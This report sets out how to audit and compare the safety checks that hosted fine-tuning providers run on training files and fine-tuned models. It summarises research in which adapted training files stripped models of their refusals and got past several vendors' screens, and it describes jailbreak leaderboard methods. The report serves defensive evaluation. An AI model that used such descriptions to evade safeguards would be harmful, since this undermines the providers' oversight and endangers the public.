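# Designing Independent Audits That Compare Fine-Tuning Safeguards Across Providers

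## Fine-tuning services and the checks they run

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples that suit one purpose. A law firm might use it to get drafts in its house style, or a shop to get answers about returns that sound like its own staff. Many customers lack the hardware for this, so they send a file of examples to a hosted fine-tuning service, and the provider (the company that runs the service) trains the model on its own computers. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered such customisation or had announced plans to.

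Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malware. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small training file could remove a model's refusals. It also found that popular, harmless training sets weakened refusals, though less, so providers have to worry about careless customers as well as malicious ones.

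Each provider decides for itself how to guard against this. In a comparative audit, an outside party sends the same files to many providers and records what each one does with them.

### How a file of examples changes a model

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* includes a ten-line sample file for a factual and sarcastic chatbot. Each line holds an instruction describing that character, a question, and the reply the customer wants. When the question is which ocean is biggest, the reply names the Pacific and adds a dig about small ponds. After training on enough lines like these, the model should also be sarcastic when answering questions that weren't in the file.

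Training works on the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Qi and colleagues write the procedure as a search for the change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the original weights, and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the instruction, the question and the desired reply in line i. p is the probability that the model produces that reply. A low total means that the model is now likely to produce the replies in the file. The formula has no term for the model's other earlier behavior, including its refusals. Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons why harmless files erode refusals. The new training may overwrite the earlier training, or training the model to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

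OpenAI and Microsoft both require at least ten examples in a training file and suggest starting with fifty good ones, although Microsoft adds that hundreds or thousands work better. An auditor's test jobs therefore don't need to be larger than a small customer's.

### The path of one job

A customer first opens an account and, with some providers, proves their identity. They then upload a training file, and the service usually runs a format check, which has nothing to do with safety. Microsoft checks that the file has the right layout and text encoding and is smaller than 512 megabytes. Together AI, a company that trains and hosts models for customers, supplies an upload tool that looks for malformed lines before the file leaves the customer's computer. An auditor who counted formatting errors as dangerous files caught would overstate how well the provider screens for harmful data.

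The customer then picks a base model (the model to train further) and starts the job, which takes minutes to hours. At the end, the service returns an identifier for the new model. It may also return checkpoints, which are working copies saved partway through training; OpenAI and Microsoft both keep the last three. Since a customer can use a checkpoint like any other model, a provider that tested only the final version could miss an unsafe checkpoint. Microsoft appears to address this, at least for paused jobs, where the checkpoint becomes available only after safety evaluations finish.

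The provider then deploys the new model by loading it onto servers where it can answer requests. On Microsoft's service, deployment is a separate step with its own permissions and an hourly hosting fee. From then on, the customer's software sends questions to the fine-tuned model and shows the answers to staff or the public, perhaps for years.

### Four checks along the path

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) lists three ways providers currently look for harmful fine-tuning: filtering the training file, evaluating the resulting model, and moderating its use. A fourth check, screening the customer, happens earlier.

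**Customer screening** checks the person or company before any file exists. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for verification before opening certain products or models. A business may have to supply its legal name, registration number and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with public records. An individual needs a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. Screening can keep someone out or make them easier to trace later, but it doesn't show the provider what an approved customer will upload. A customer who fails keeps their existing access, but OpenAI gives no further details about the decision.

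Some researchers want governments to require know-your-customer checks at companies that rent out computing power. Ansari (2026) reviews these proposals in *Beyond Training* and points out that they suit large, identifiable customers with long jobs better than streams of small automated requests. Fine-tuning falls somewhere in between, since every job belongs to an account but may be tiny.

**The data screen** checks the training file before training starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, describes a screen for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the screen finds such content above a set severity, the job fails, the customer gets a message naming the categories, and Microsoft does not charge for the job. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

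A data screen can stop a job before the provider spends anything on training. But it checks only the text, while the danger lies in what the model will do after learning from it. A screen can therefore miss data that would make a model harmful or flag data that wouldn't. For example, a company building a tool to detect abuse may have good reason to upload abusive messages.

Not all rejections are explained as fully as Microsoft's. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe without saying what was wrong with it. The customer had run the entries through OpenAI's moderation model at a very strict setting, and it flagged none of them. The same file had also trained successfully on the older GPT-3.5. This is one customer's account, and the file may have contained something that the moderation model does not look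 for. But the customer could not find out, and an auditor in the same position would know only that the file had failed.

**The post-training check** tests the fine-tuned model before the customer may use it. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model and measures how often it produces content in the same four categories. If the rate is above an acceptable level, the customer gets a message that the model cannot be deployed. As before, the message names the categories and the customer is not charged. This check can catch damage, including accidental damage, that reading the training file would not reveal. It can also miss harmful behaviour that the test questions don't trigger.

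How much harmful fine-tuning a provider catches at this stage depends heavily on what information its check can use. Egler and colleagues built an AI agent that could read the training file, question the model before and after training, and run tests of its own design. They tried it on eight models fine-tuned for harm and five fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, auditing each model twenty times. With false alarms allowed in 1% of the audits of ordinary models, the agent caught 19.4% of the harmful cases when it could use only a standard set of harmful questions, 23.1% when it could only read the file, and 56.2% when it had every tool. These cases were deliberately hard, and basic moderation of the files had missed them, so the results are little evidence of how often a commercial check catches cruder attempts. They do suggest that a provider that tests the model without consulting the training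 file will miss some harmful fine-tuning it could have caught.

**Monitoring of use** begins once the model is answering requests, and it is the only one of the four checks that can examine what people actually ask for. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives errors and a warning email, and if it carries on, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI may also delay an answer while it runs further checks, or block a single end user. It says its enforcement currently concentrates on suspicious biological and chemical activity. Older fine-tuned models may well be treated differently. Unlike the earlier checks, monitoring can interrupt misuse in progress, though it may take days to reach its most serious penalty.

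Few developers rely on a single safeguard. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a growing practice of combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. A provider may therefore be able to justify a lenient data screen if it has later checks that work.

### Closed-model vendors and hosts of open-weight models

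That answer is available only while the model stays on the provider's servers. Qi and colleagues describe how this works for closed models: the customer uploads a file, the provider trains the model privately, and the customer gets access to the finished model but not its weights. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defences against harmful fine-tuning, assumes this arrangement and concludes that the provider is fully responsible for safety.

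An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Customers can fine-tune it on their own data and run it on infrastructure they control, as Axios noted in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). They can also pay a host to do the training. Customers who fine-tune a model with Together AI can then download it and run it elsewhere or have Together AI serve it, according to the company's *Deploy a fine-tuned model*.

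Ansari distinguishes controls inside the model, such as trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove, from controls that the platform runs around the model, which can survive fine-tuning. A filter on the host's servers is the second kind, and it keeps working however badly the training has damaged the model. Once a customer downloads the weights, the host can no longer filter or monitor that copy, so it has to catch any problems before the download.

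An auditor has to record, for each base model and service, whether customers can download the fine-tuned model, because the answer can vary within one company. Thinking Machines developed the open-weight model in the Axios story and also offers fine-tuning of it on its own platform. Microsoft lists OpenAI's closed models for fine-tuning alongside open-weight ones such as Llama and Qwen. Even when the base model is open-weight, Microsoft does not let customers download the fine-tuned version from its serverless service, where they use a model without managing the machines.

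A provider that hosts open-weight models could fairly argue that its checks matter less than a closed vendor's, because anyone it turns away can download the original weights and train them on rented machines. The strength of this argument depends on how many people would go to that trouble, which an audit of providers cannot measure. The argument is a reason to report results for downloadable models separately. Those results are still useful because the host supplies hardware and convenience that some customers would otherwise lack.

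Qi and Egler both experimented on models from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and, according to its *Deprecations*, will accept no new training jobs after 6 January 2027.

### What a comparative audit asks

Given the same input, which provider stops what, at which check, and at what cost to legitimate customers?

An auditor who sends one file to ten providers gives their data screens the same input, but not their post-training checks. Those checks examine the fine-tuned models, which will differ because the providers offer different base models and one file may damage some of them more than others. A fine-tuned model may pass because the check is lenient or because the file did little damage to the base model. The base model can matter even within one company, if the forum complaint about GPT-3.5 and its successors is accurate.

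The auditor also needs to know at which stage a job stopped. A file that fails the data screen never reaches the post-training check, so a strict screen leaves few chances to observe the later check. Some safeguards produce no rejection. Egler and colleagues mention defences that alter the training, for instance by mixing in safety examples. The customer would see the job succeed and receive a model that still refuses harmful requests. An auditor who only counted rejections would wrongly conclude that the provider had done nothing.

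A provider could stop every dangerous file by stopping every file, so an auditor needs two figures for each check. The detection rate is the share of stand-in datasets (harmless files built so that a working safeguard should react to them) that the provider stops. The false rejection rate is the share of comparable ordinary files that it also stops. Results from Egler and colleagues show that the two are closely linked. With all its tools, their agent caught 6.2% of harmful cases when they allowed no false alarms, 56.2% when they allowed 1%, and 60.1% at 5%. These figures could easily shift with a different set of models, because the researchers ran only a hundred audits of five ordinary models, so 1% is a single audit. For a provider with 10,000 legitimate jobs a year, a 1% false rejection rate would mean rejecting a hundred of them, and some of those customers, like the one on OpenAI's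 forum, would not know what to fix.

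## What existing comparisons show and leave out

Several organisations already compare how well AI companies guard against misuse. Some grade companies on what they publish, some try to break the safeguards, and some send the same requests to each company's released models. An auditor of fine-tuning services can borrow from all of this work, but none of it involves sending the same training files to every provider.

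### Grades based on documents

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a report card on nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For one of its 37 indicators, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", the Institute's staff look up whether each company has published the weights of its best model, whether it offers hosted fine-tuning, and what protections it describes. They rely mainly on public documents, and stopped collecting information for the 2026 edition on 3 June. They also sent the companies a general survey, which five of the nine answered.

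Outside experts then grade the companies, but they don't grade the fine-tuning indicator separately. It belongs to a group of nine called Current Harms, along with benchmark scores, watermarking, privacy, safety incidents and military work. Each expert gives a company one letter for the whole group, weighing the nine indicators as they see fit, and the Institute averages the results. A reader therefore can't tell from the grade how the experts judged a company's fine-tuning safeguards. For example, Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its best model's weights without any protection against tampering, got a C-. xAI keeps its best model's weights private but got an F. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images, including of minors.

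Six of the nine entries deal only with model weights. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also describe hosted fine-tuning, and they have changed since the Future of Life Institute published its July 2025 edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the winter edition on 2 December 2025. That edition no longer had a statement about OpenAI's protections.

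| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude 3 Haiku; "Safety mitigations are in place" | GPT-4o and o4-mini; same statement | Gemini 2.0 Flash; same statement |
| Winter 2025 | Claude 3 Haiku; same statement | Three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini; no statement | Five Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models; same statement |
| Summer 2026 | Claude 3 Haiku; same statement | Three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini; no statement; service closing | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and three Gemini 2.5 models; same statement |

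The Future of Life Institute gave no reason for the change. OpenAI may have removed a check, or the Institute's staff may not have found a document about the newer models. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), who had used the services, reported in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that OpenAI moderated fine-tuning, including for GPT-4.1, and that Google's Vertex AI service did not. Yet in late 2025 the Institute credited Google with protections and did not mention OpenAI's.

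Both accounts could be accurate, because "safety mitigations" might mean filters on the finished model's answers rather than a check on the training. In both 2025 editions, the Institute's link for Google led to a page about safety settings in the Gemini API, although the entry was about Vertex AI. Murphy and colleagues warn that the two services behave quite differently. A reader can't tell from the entry which check Google is supposed to have, and an auditor would need to know that before testing it.

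The Anthropic entry has another problem. Customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon Bedrock, so Amazon is the provider, and the Institute's source is a page Amazon wrote. But Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI aren't among the nine companies, because the Institute mostly picks companies for the strength of the models they develop.

Even a precise, up-to-date document wouldn't show whether a check works. A screen that stops 5% of harmful files could have the same description as one that stops 95%. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its definition of the indicator also assumes that some safeguards stay on, since it describes hosted fine-tuning as taking place on a platform "where core safety filters remain active". An audit would have to test whether those filters do remain active and how much they catch.

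### Attacks on several vendors

Murphy and colleagues bypassed the safeguards on fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, producing models that complied with harmful requests. This is strong evidence that these services were not safe against skilled attackers, whatever the companies wrote in their documents. The researchers also scored each fine-tuned model on 60 harmful requests, from 0 for useless answers to 1 for the most useful ones. Those scores could be mistaken for a ranking of the companies' safeguards.

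The researchers did not use the same files for every provider, though. When one provider's check flagged their first files, they prepared different ones for that provider, and its score reflects the files that got through. A provider that rejects the first attempt can therefore get the same score as one with no check. Suppose one provider accepts an attacker's first file, while a stricter one rejects twenty and accepts the twenty-first. An attack study would count both as broken, even though the stricter provider made the attacker work much harder and had twenty chances to notice the account.

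The result also depends on how much skill and patience the researchers put into each target, and on whether they could reuse what they learned from earlier targets. A more capable base model may also give more useful answers to harmful requests, which would make its provider look worse.

Tuning an attack to its target is still useful because real attackers adapt. A provider that had only learned to recognise a fixed set of files would do well in an audit that used those files and badly against anyone who changed them. A study like Murphy and colleagues' is therefore better evidence than a same-file comparison of whether a determined attacker can get past a provider's safeguards. To rank providers with tuned attacks, researchers would need to set the same budget for each one and report how much of it they had used when they first succeeded.

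### Tests of released models

FAR.AI, the research nonprofit where most of the *Jailbreak-Tuning* team worked, has since tried something similar with released models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models by what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Outside experts reviewed half of the requests and sometimes disagreed about whether those on chemistry and explosives were clearly harmful. The researchers therefore tested the requests on the models without a jailbreak, and the models refused nearly all of them.

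The team then combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they narrowed the field in stages:

1. They tried all 1,500 attacks on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests per domain, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
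3. They ran what was left on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
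| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. The figure for Claude and GPT is a statistical lower bound, because the next attempt could succeed even after a thousand failures.

Automated graders classified each attack as a success or a failure. When the researchers compared these grades with human judgements of 600 answers, they found that the graders missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than reported. For a ranking, it matters more whether the error rates are similar across models. Among the weaker models they were, with graders missing 24.7% of successes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5.

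FAR.AI's announcement describes the test conditions as identical, but they differed slightly. Timm and colleagues tested Gemini two weeks before the other three models and gave it a lower limit on answer length. In the first stage, they ran Claude and GPT at a medium reasoning level and Gemini and Grok at a high one. They argue that these differences don't affect the ranking. The length limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers, and more reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower reasoning setting put the two strongest models, Claude and GPT, at a disadvantage.

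That argument is convincing when the gap is between 63 jailbreaks and none. If two providers were only a few points apart, small differences in conditions could decide which ranked higher. Conditions will differ more in a fine-tuning audit, starting with the base models.

The choice of attacks changed the totals a lot but had little effect on where the weaknesses appeared. Success rates for the random and expert attacks had a correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models and five domains. The tester had not tailored the expert attacks to any particular model. This result is mildly encouraging for an auditor, who will never have a perfectly representative set of training files, because a different set might change every provider's detection rate but leave their ranking much the same. However, the correlation comes from only ten combinations of model and domain, and from chat requests rather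 than training files.

Results can also go out of date quickly. Expert attackers found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. It requires a model to resist common, publicly known jailbreaks that other developers already defend against. Failing is informative because the developer could have copied a defence that works elsewhere, but passing is weaker evidence because the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. A similar standard for fine-tuning could require providers to block the kinds of training files that most of their competitors block. Setting it would require testing the same files at many providers.

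The leaderboard does not test fine-tuning. Timm and colleagues sent every attack as an ordinary chat request and uploaded no training files. The Future of Life Institute listed none of the four models for hosted fine-tuning in its 2026 edition. A company could have excellent safeguards on its newest model but weak screening of training data for the older models it lets customers train.

FAR.AI's ranking also doesn't penalise models for refusing harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces a Safety Index that includes this penalty. The index tests models on harmful requests and on harmless ones about the same types of harm. Its score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, giving more weight to the refusals. Four of the five test sets are public, and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth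 to test whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and data privacy, where the right response depends on judgement or context.

In an audit of fine-tuning safeguards, a single score would hide which kinds of errors each provider makes. Two providers could get the same score even if one missed too many stand-in datasets and the other rejected too many ordinary files. A company with ordinary data would mostly want to know about the rejections.

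Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally, without the safety classifiers that a host might add. Local testing makes sense for estimating what a motivated attacker could get out of an open-weight model, since anyone can download it, but it doesn't measure the hosts' own filters. A fine-tuning audit tests those filters too, so the auditor has to use the hosts' services even when the weights can be downloaded.

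The Safety Index tests models' answers, not fine-tuning. So do the misuse benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which cover 54 models and estimate the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the estimate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. An auditor has a similar reason to keep stand-in datasets private, because a provider that had seen them could train its screen to recognise them.

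### The missing same-file audit

No published audit appears to have sent identical files to many fine-tuning providers. A search of the preprint server arXiv for work since 2025 found none, though a company or government body may have run one without publishing a paper there. In the closest match, Egler and colleagues tested their own detection agent and did not compare providers.

Cost is unlikely to be the main reason. Murphy and colleagues paid about $50 per job on average to fine-tune closed models, and each job took between 1.5 and 4 hours. At that price, sending 100 files to each of ten providers would cost about $50,000 if every job ran, and less if some providers rejected files before training. Researchers have also run this kind of test in another industry, by placing undercover orders with DNA synthesis companies.

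## Choosing providers and turning their statements into testable claims

An auditor starts by listing the services to test and the claims each provider makes about its safeguards. Both lists can go out of date within months, so every entry needs a date.

### Rules for including a service

The auditor should publish the rules for choosing providers before applying them, so that nobody can accuse the auditor of picking easy targets. The simplest rule is open sign-up, which means a new customer can start a fine-tuning job right away. Microsoft, for example, offers fine-tuning of GPT-5 only in private preview, so GPT-5 would not qualify. An auditor who got in by invitation would learn how Microsoft treats invited customers, and it may treat other customers differently.

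Market share is harder to apply because providers rarely publish how many fine-tuning jobs they run. A Microsoft blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), mentions "hundreds of customers" for those two models, but an auditor would need similar figures from other companies to work out a share. Total cloud revenue could be a rough substitute. The auditor should also pick a few small hosts at random. Most customers encounter the safeguards of large providers, but someone with bad intentions can shop around and may well choose a small host.

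Auditors can send the same file to every provider only if they use the same training method, because each method needs different data. The examples so far in this report all use supervised fine-tuning, where the customer supplies questions and the desired replies. Some services also offer direct preference optimisation, which needs pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement fine-tuning, which needs a grader to score the model's answers. A first audit should use only supervised fine-tuning because it is widely available. Microsoft, for example, offers it for every model on its list except o4-mini and GPT-5. The results of such an audit wouldn't show how well a provider guards the other methods.

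The auditor could limit the audit to models that take in and produce text. Where a provider offers both an open-weight and a closed model, the auditor could test both, because the provider may not run the same checks on each.

Providers can vary their service by location, and Thinking Machines reserves the right to do so in its terms. Microsoft trains GPT-4.1 in Illinois or Sweden under its standard option, while its cheaper global option may use capacity elsewhere. The auditor should open all accounts in one country, choose the same kind of training option throughout, and treat any second region as a separate test.

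### The services open in December 2026

OpenAI's withdrawal shows how quickly the list can shrink. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new users on 7 May 2026 and will stop taking new jobs from anyone on 6 January 2027. On 2 July it also closed the service to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI still displayed the wind-down notice after it began recommending GPT-6.2 Astra to developers, so it doesn't seem to have reversed the decision.

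The choice of models has also shrunk. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 edition included four, but OpenAI had already scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano for shutdown on 23 October, which leaves GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

An auditor who starts in December therefore has about a month to test OpenAI's checks on new fine-tuning jobs, and needs a partner whose account still qualifies. OpenAI may trust a long-standing customer more than a new one, so results from the partner's account belong in a separate table. After 6 January, the auditor should list OpenAI as withdrawn and leave its data screen and post-training check unscored.

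OpenAI's models will remain available for fine-tuning through Microsoft. According to davevoutila, Microsoft will offer fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 until it retires the base model. It closed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to new fine-tuning customers after 31 March 2026, and promised existing customers that training would continue until at least "2026-09-31". That date doesn't exist, so an auditor would have to ask Microsoft for the correct one.

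The table lists candidates for the audit. The Google and Amazon models come from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 edition, and the Microsoft models come from the company's own May list. The table also includes Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, and Mistral, a French developer, because both have sold hosted fine-tuning. Their current model lists still need checking.

| Provider | Models for supervised fine-tuning | To settle before testing |
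|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Bedrock) | Claude 3 Haiku | Whether it still accepts jobs, and what else customers can train |
| Fireworks | Open-weight models | Current models and sign-up rules |
| Google (Vertex AI) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and three Gemini 2.5 models | Whether all four are still open |
| Microsoft (Foundry) | Three GPT-4.1 models; gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Ministral 3B | Which checks cover the four open-weight models, which are in public preview |
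| Mistral | Its own models | Whether new customers can still start jobs |
| Nebius | Open-weight models, including gpt-oss and Qwen3 | Sign-up rules and documented checks |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Access through an existing customer, before 6 January 2027 |
| Thinking Machines (Tinker) | Its own open-weight model and other developers' | Current models, and permission to benchmark |
| Together AI | Open-weight models | Current models |

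### Holding the base model constant

If several hosts train the same open-weight model on the same file, the resulting models should be nearly identical. Any disagreement between the hosts' post-training checks is then much more likely to come from the checks themselves.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b is a good candidate. Microsoft added it to its fine-tuning service in late 2025, and the cloud company Nebius also offers it. The two hosts' copies may differ slightly, though. Nebius trains a version that another company, Unsloth, repackaged to store each weight in 16 bits, whereas OpenAI released most of the weights in a 4-bit format. Before any training, the auditor can send both copies the same questions and compare how often they refuse.

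The settings also need to match across providers. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Nebius offers both LoRA and full training, so the auditor should choose LoRA there.

Automatic settings are risky because each host may choose different values. If a customer leaves the batch size (the number of examples behind each update) to Microsoft, the service sets it to 0.2% of the examples, or one example for a 500-line file. The service can also set the number of passes through the data. The auditor should enter these values by hand wherever hosts allow it. The same number may still mean different things on different hosts. Microsoft's learning-rate setting, which controls the size of each update, is a multiple of the rate from the model's original training, while another host might use the rate itself.

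Some variation will remain, partly because training involves random choices that depend on a number called the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on 150 fine-tuned checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets. Harmfulness scores changed with the seed even when the data and settings stayed the same. They also changed with the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

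The same file could therefore pass a post-training check one day and fail it the next, even if the provider changed nothing. Using the same seed everywhere wouldn't solve this, because hosts may run different training software. The auditor has to train on each file more than once. A data screen doesn't have this problem, since it reads the file before training starts.

Most closed models don't allow this kind of comparison, because customers can't fine-tune Gemini, for example, without accepting Google's checks. If Google let through more models fine-tuned on the same file than Amazon did, Google's check might be more lenient, or the file might have damaged Google's base model less. The auditor can report and compare only the results a customer got by submitting that file to each company.

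GPT-4.1 is a temporary exception. OpenAI and Microsoft both offer fine-tuning of the April 2025 version, so until 6 January a partner with a qualifying OpenAI account could send the same files to both companies and compare their checks on one closed model.

Results for a host's open-weight models may not apply to its closed ones. Microsoft, for example, supports automatic deployment and pausing a job only for OpenAI's models, and its safety checks may also differ between the two groups.

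### Building the claim register

The claim register is a dated list of what each provider says its safeguards do, with each entry worded so that a test could contradict it. To write an entry, the auditor:

1. saves a dated copy of the provider's document;
2. copies out the sentence about the safeguard, noting whether the provider says it does something or only that it may;
3. records which models, customers and training methods the sentence covers;
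4. rewrites the sentence as a claim with a visible result;
5. writes down what observation would contradict the claim;
6. notes what nobody outside the company could check.

The auditor should finish all six steps before running any tests. Otherwise, they would be tempted to interpret a vague sentence in whichever way made the results look most interesting.

OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a post-training check with 13 categories, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm, and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many examples fail in one category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. Customers can also see the results in the job's event log.

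This gives the auditor two testable claims. The first is that OpenAI checks every model after supervised fine-tuning. A successful job with no safety results in its log would contradict this. The second is that OpenAI blocks every model that fails a category, which would be false if a model kept answering requests after a reported failure.

Both claims could be true even if the check were very weak, because OpenAI publishes neither its test questions nor its thresholds. Suppose a fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to half of an auditor's questions about illicit acts. OpenAI could reply that the model had passed OpenAI's own test, and the register would show no broken claim. Four categories are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI defines "advice", "propaganda", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive" by reference to its policies. The auditor would have to work out from those policies what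 each one covers.

The auditor also has to read the event logs carefully. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer posted the log of a GPT-4.1 mini job. After about 47 minutes of training, OpenAI began evaluating the new model against its usage policies, but one evaluation hit repeated internal errors and the whole job failed. An auditor who looked only at the final status would mistakenly credit OpenAI with stopping a harmful model.

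OpenAI doesn't mention a data screen in the guide, but customers have run into one. The thread *Fine-tuning blocked* is about an "unsafe training file" error, and one customer there complained that OpenAI had blocked a dataset it accepted a month earlier. The auditor should record this screen as a customer observation rather than a claim by OpenAI. If the complaint is accurate, the screen can change without notice, which is a reason to send each file to all providers within a few days.

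**Microsoft.** Microsoft makes some easily tested claims about its data screen and post-training check, such as that it doesn't charge for failed jobs and that customers' own filter settings don't affect the thresholds.

A question on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), is consistent with the claim about filter settings. Ayala reported that Microsoft had approved the customer's organisation to modify its content filters, but the data screen still stopped a job over violent material, which the organisation needed to train a classifier. The error concerned the validation file, a separate set of examples for measuring progress, so the screen evidently checks that file too.

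The most important claim is that the data screen stops harmful content above a set severity. This is harder to test because Microsoft doesn't specify the threshold in its description, so any file that got through might have been below it. The auditor could instead submit several versions of a file, from mild to severe. If the screen rejected a milder version and accepted a more severe one, it could not be applying a consistent threshold.

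The auditor also needs the current version of Microsoft's description. The November 2025 version covers only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. New customers can no longer fine-tune the two GPT-4o models, and GPT-4 was not on Microsoft's May 2026 list. Read literally, the description no longer covers any model a new customer could train.

In a newer statement on data privacy, Microsoft still describes safety evaluations of fine-tuned models, without limiting them to those three, but doesn't mention a data screen. Microsoft may have dropped the screen, or may have seen no reason to mention it in a privacy statement. The auditor should ask Microsoft which models each check covers, and mark the data screen entry as provisional until it answers.

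An auditor has much less to test at **Thinking Machines Lab**. In its *Service Terms of Use*, revised on 10 January 2026, the company reserves "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor what customers upload and how they use the service. No observation could contradict this, because the company would be within its terms whether it stopped every dangerous file or none.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, updated on 15 July 2026, lists many things customers must not do, such as helping to create biological weapons or malicious code. The company doesn't describe any check that enforces the list. An auditor who wrote "Thinking Machines screens for weapons data" in the register would be recording a claim the company hasn't made.

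The terms do commit Thinking Machines to making "commercially reasonable efforts" to give written notice if it suspends a customer. Enterprise customers can negotiate different terms, so the entry should say that it describes the standard ones. The terms also forbid customers from benchmarking the service or hiding their identity, so an auditor would need legal advice or permission before opening an account.

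| Provider | Testable claim | Observation that would contradict it | Untestable from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It checks every model after supervised fine-tuning | A successful job with no safety results in its log | The questions and thresholds |
| OpenAI | It blocks any model that fails a category | A model that answers requests after a reported failure | Whether it reports every failure |
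| Microsoft | Its data screen stops harmful content above a set severity | The screen rejects a mild file and accepts a stronger version | The severity level, if Microsoft doesn't disclose it |
| Microsoft | It withholds models that fail its post-training check | A model that the customer can deploy after a failure message | The acceptable rate of harmful answers, and whether Microsoft logs only the verdict |
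| Microsoft | It doesn't charge for jobs that fail a safety check | A charge for such a job | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines | None about monitoring, which it may or may not do | None | How much it monitors, if it takes no visible action |
| Thinking Machines | It tries to notify customers of suspensions in writing | Repeated suspensions without notice | How hard it tried |

For Google and Amazon, the register needs statements from the companies themselves, because the Future of Life Institute's phrase "Safety mitigations are in place" is too vague to test.

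### Providers that promise nothing

If Thinking Machines accepted every stand-in dataset, it would not be breaking any promise about screening, and the auditor should say so when publishing the result. The auditor would still send it the same files it sends other providers and publish its detection rate, because someone deciding where to fine-tune a model, or a government worried about misuse, needs to know what a provider stops whether or not it promised anything.

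The auditor should report broken claims and detection rates separately. Suppose Provider A claims to stop all harmful files and stops 70% of the stand-ins, while Provider B makes no claim and stops 10%. A list of broken claims would make Provider A look worse, even though it stops seven times as many stand-ins. If that list were the audit's main result, providers would have a reason to publish less about their safeguards.

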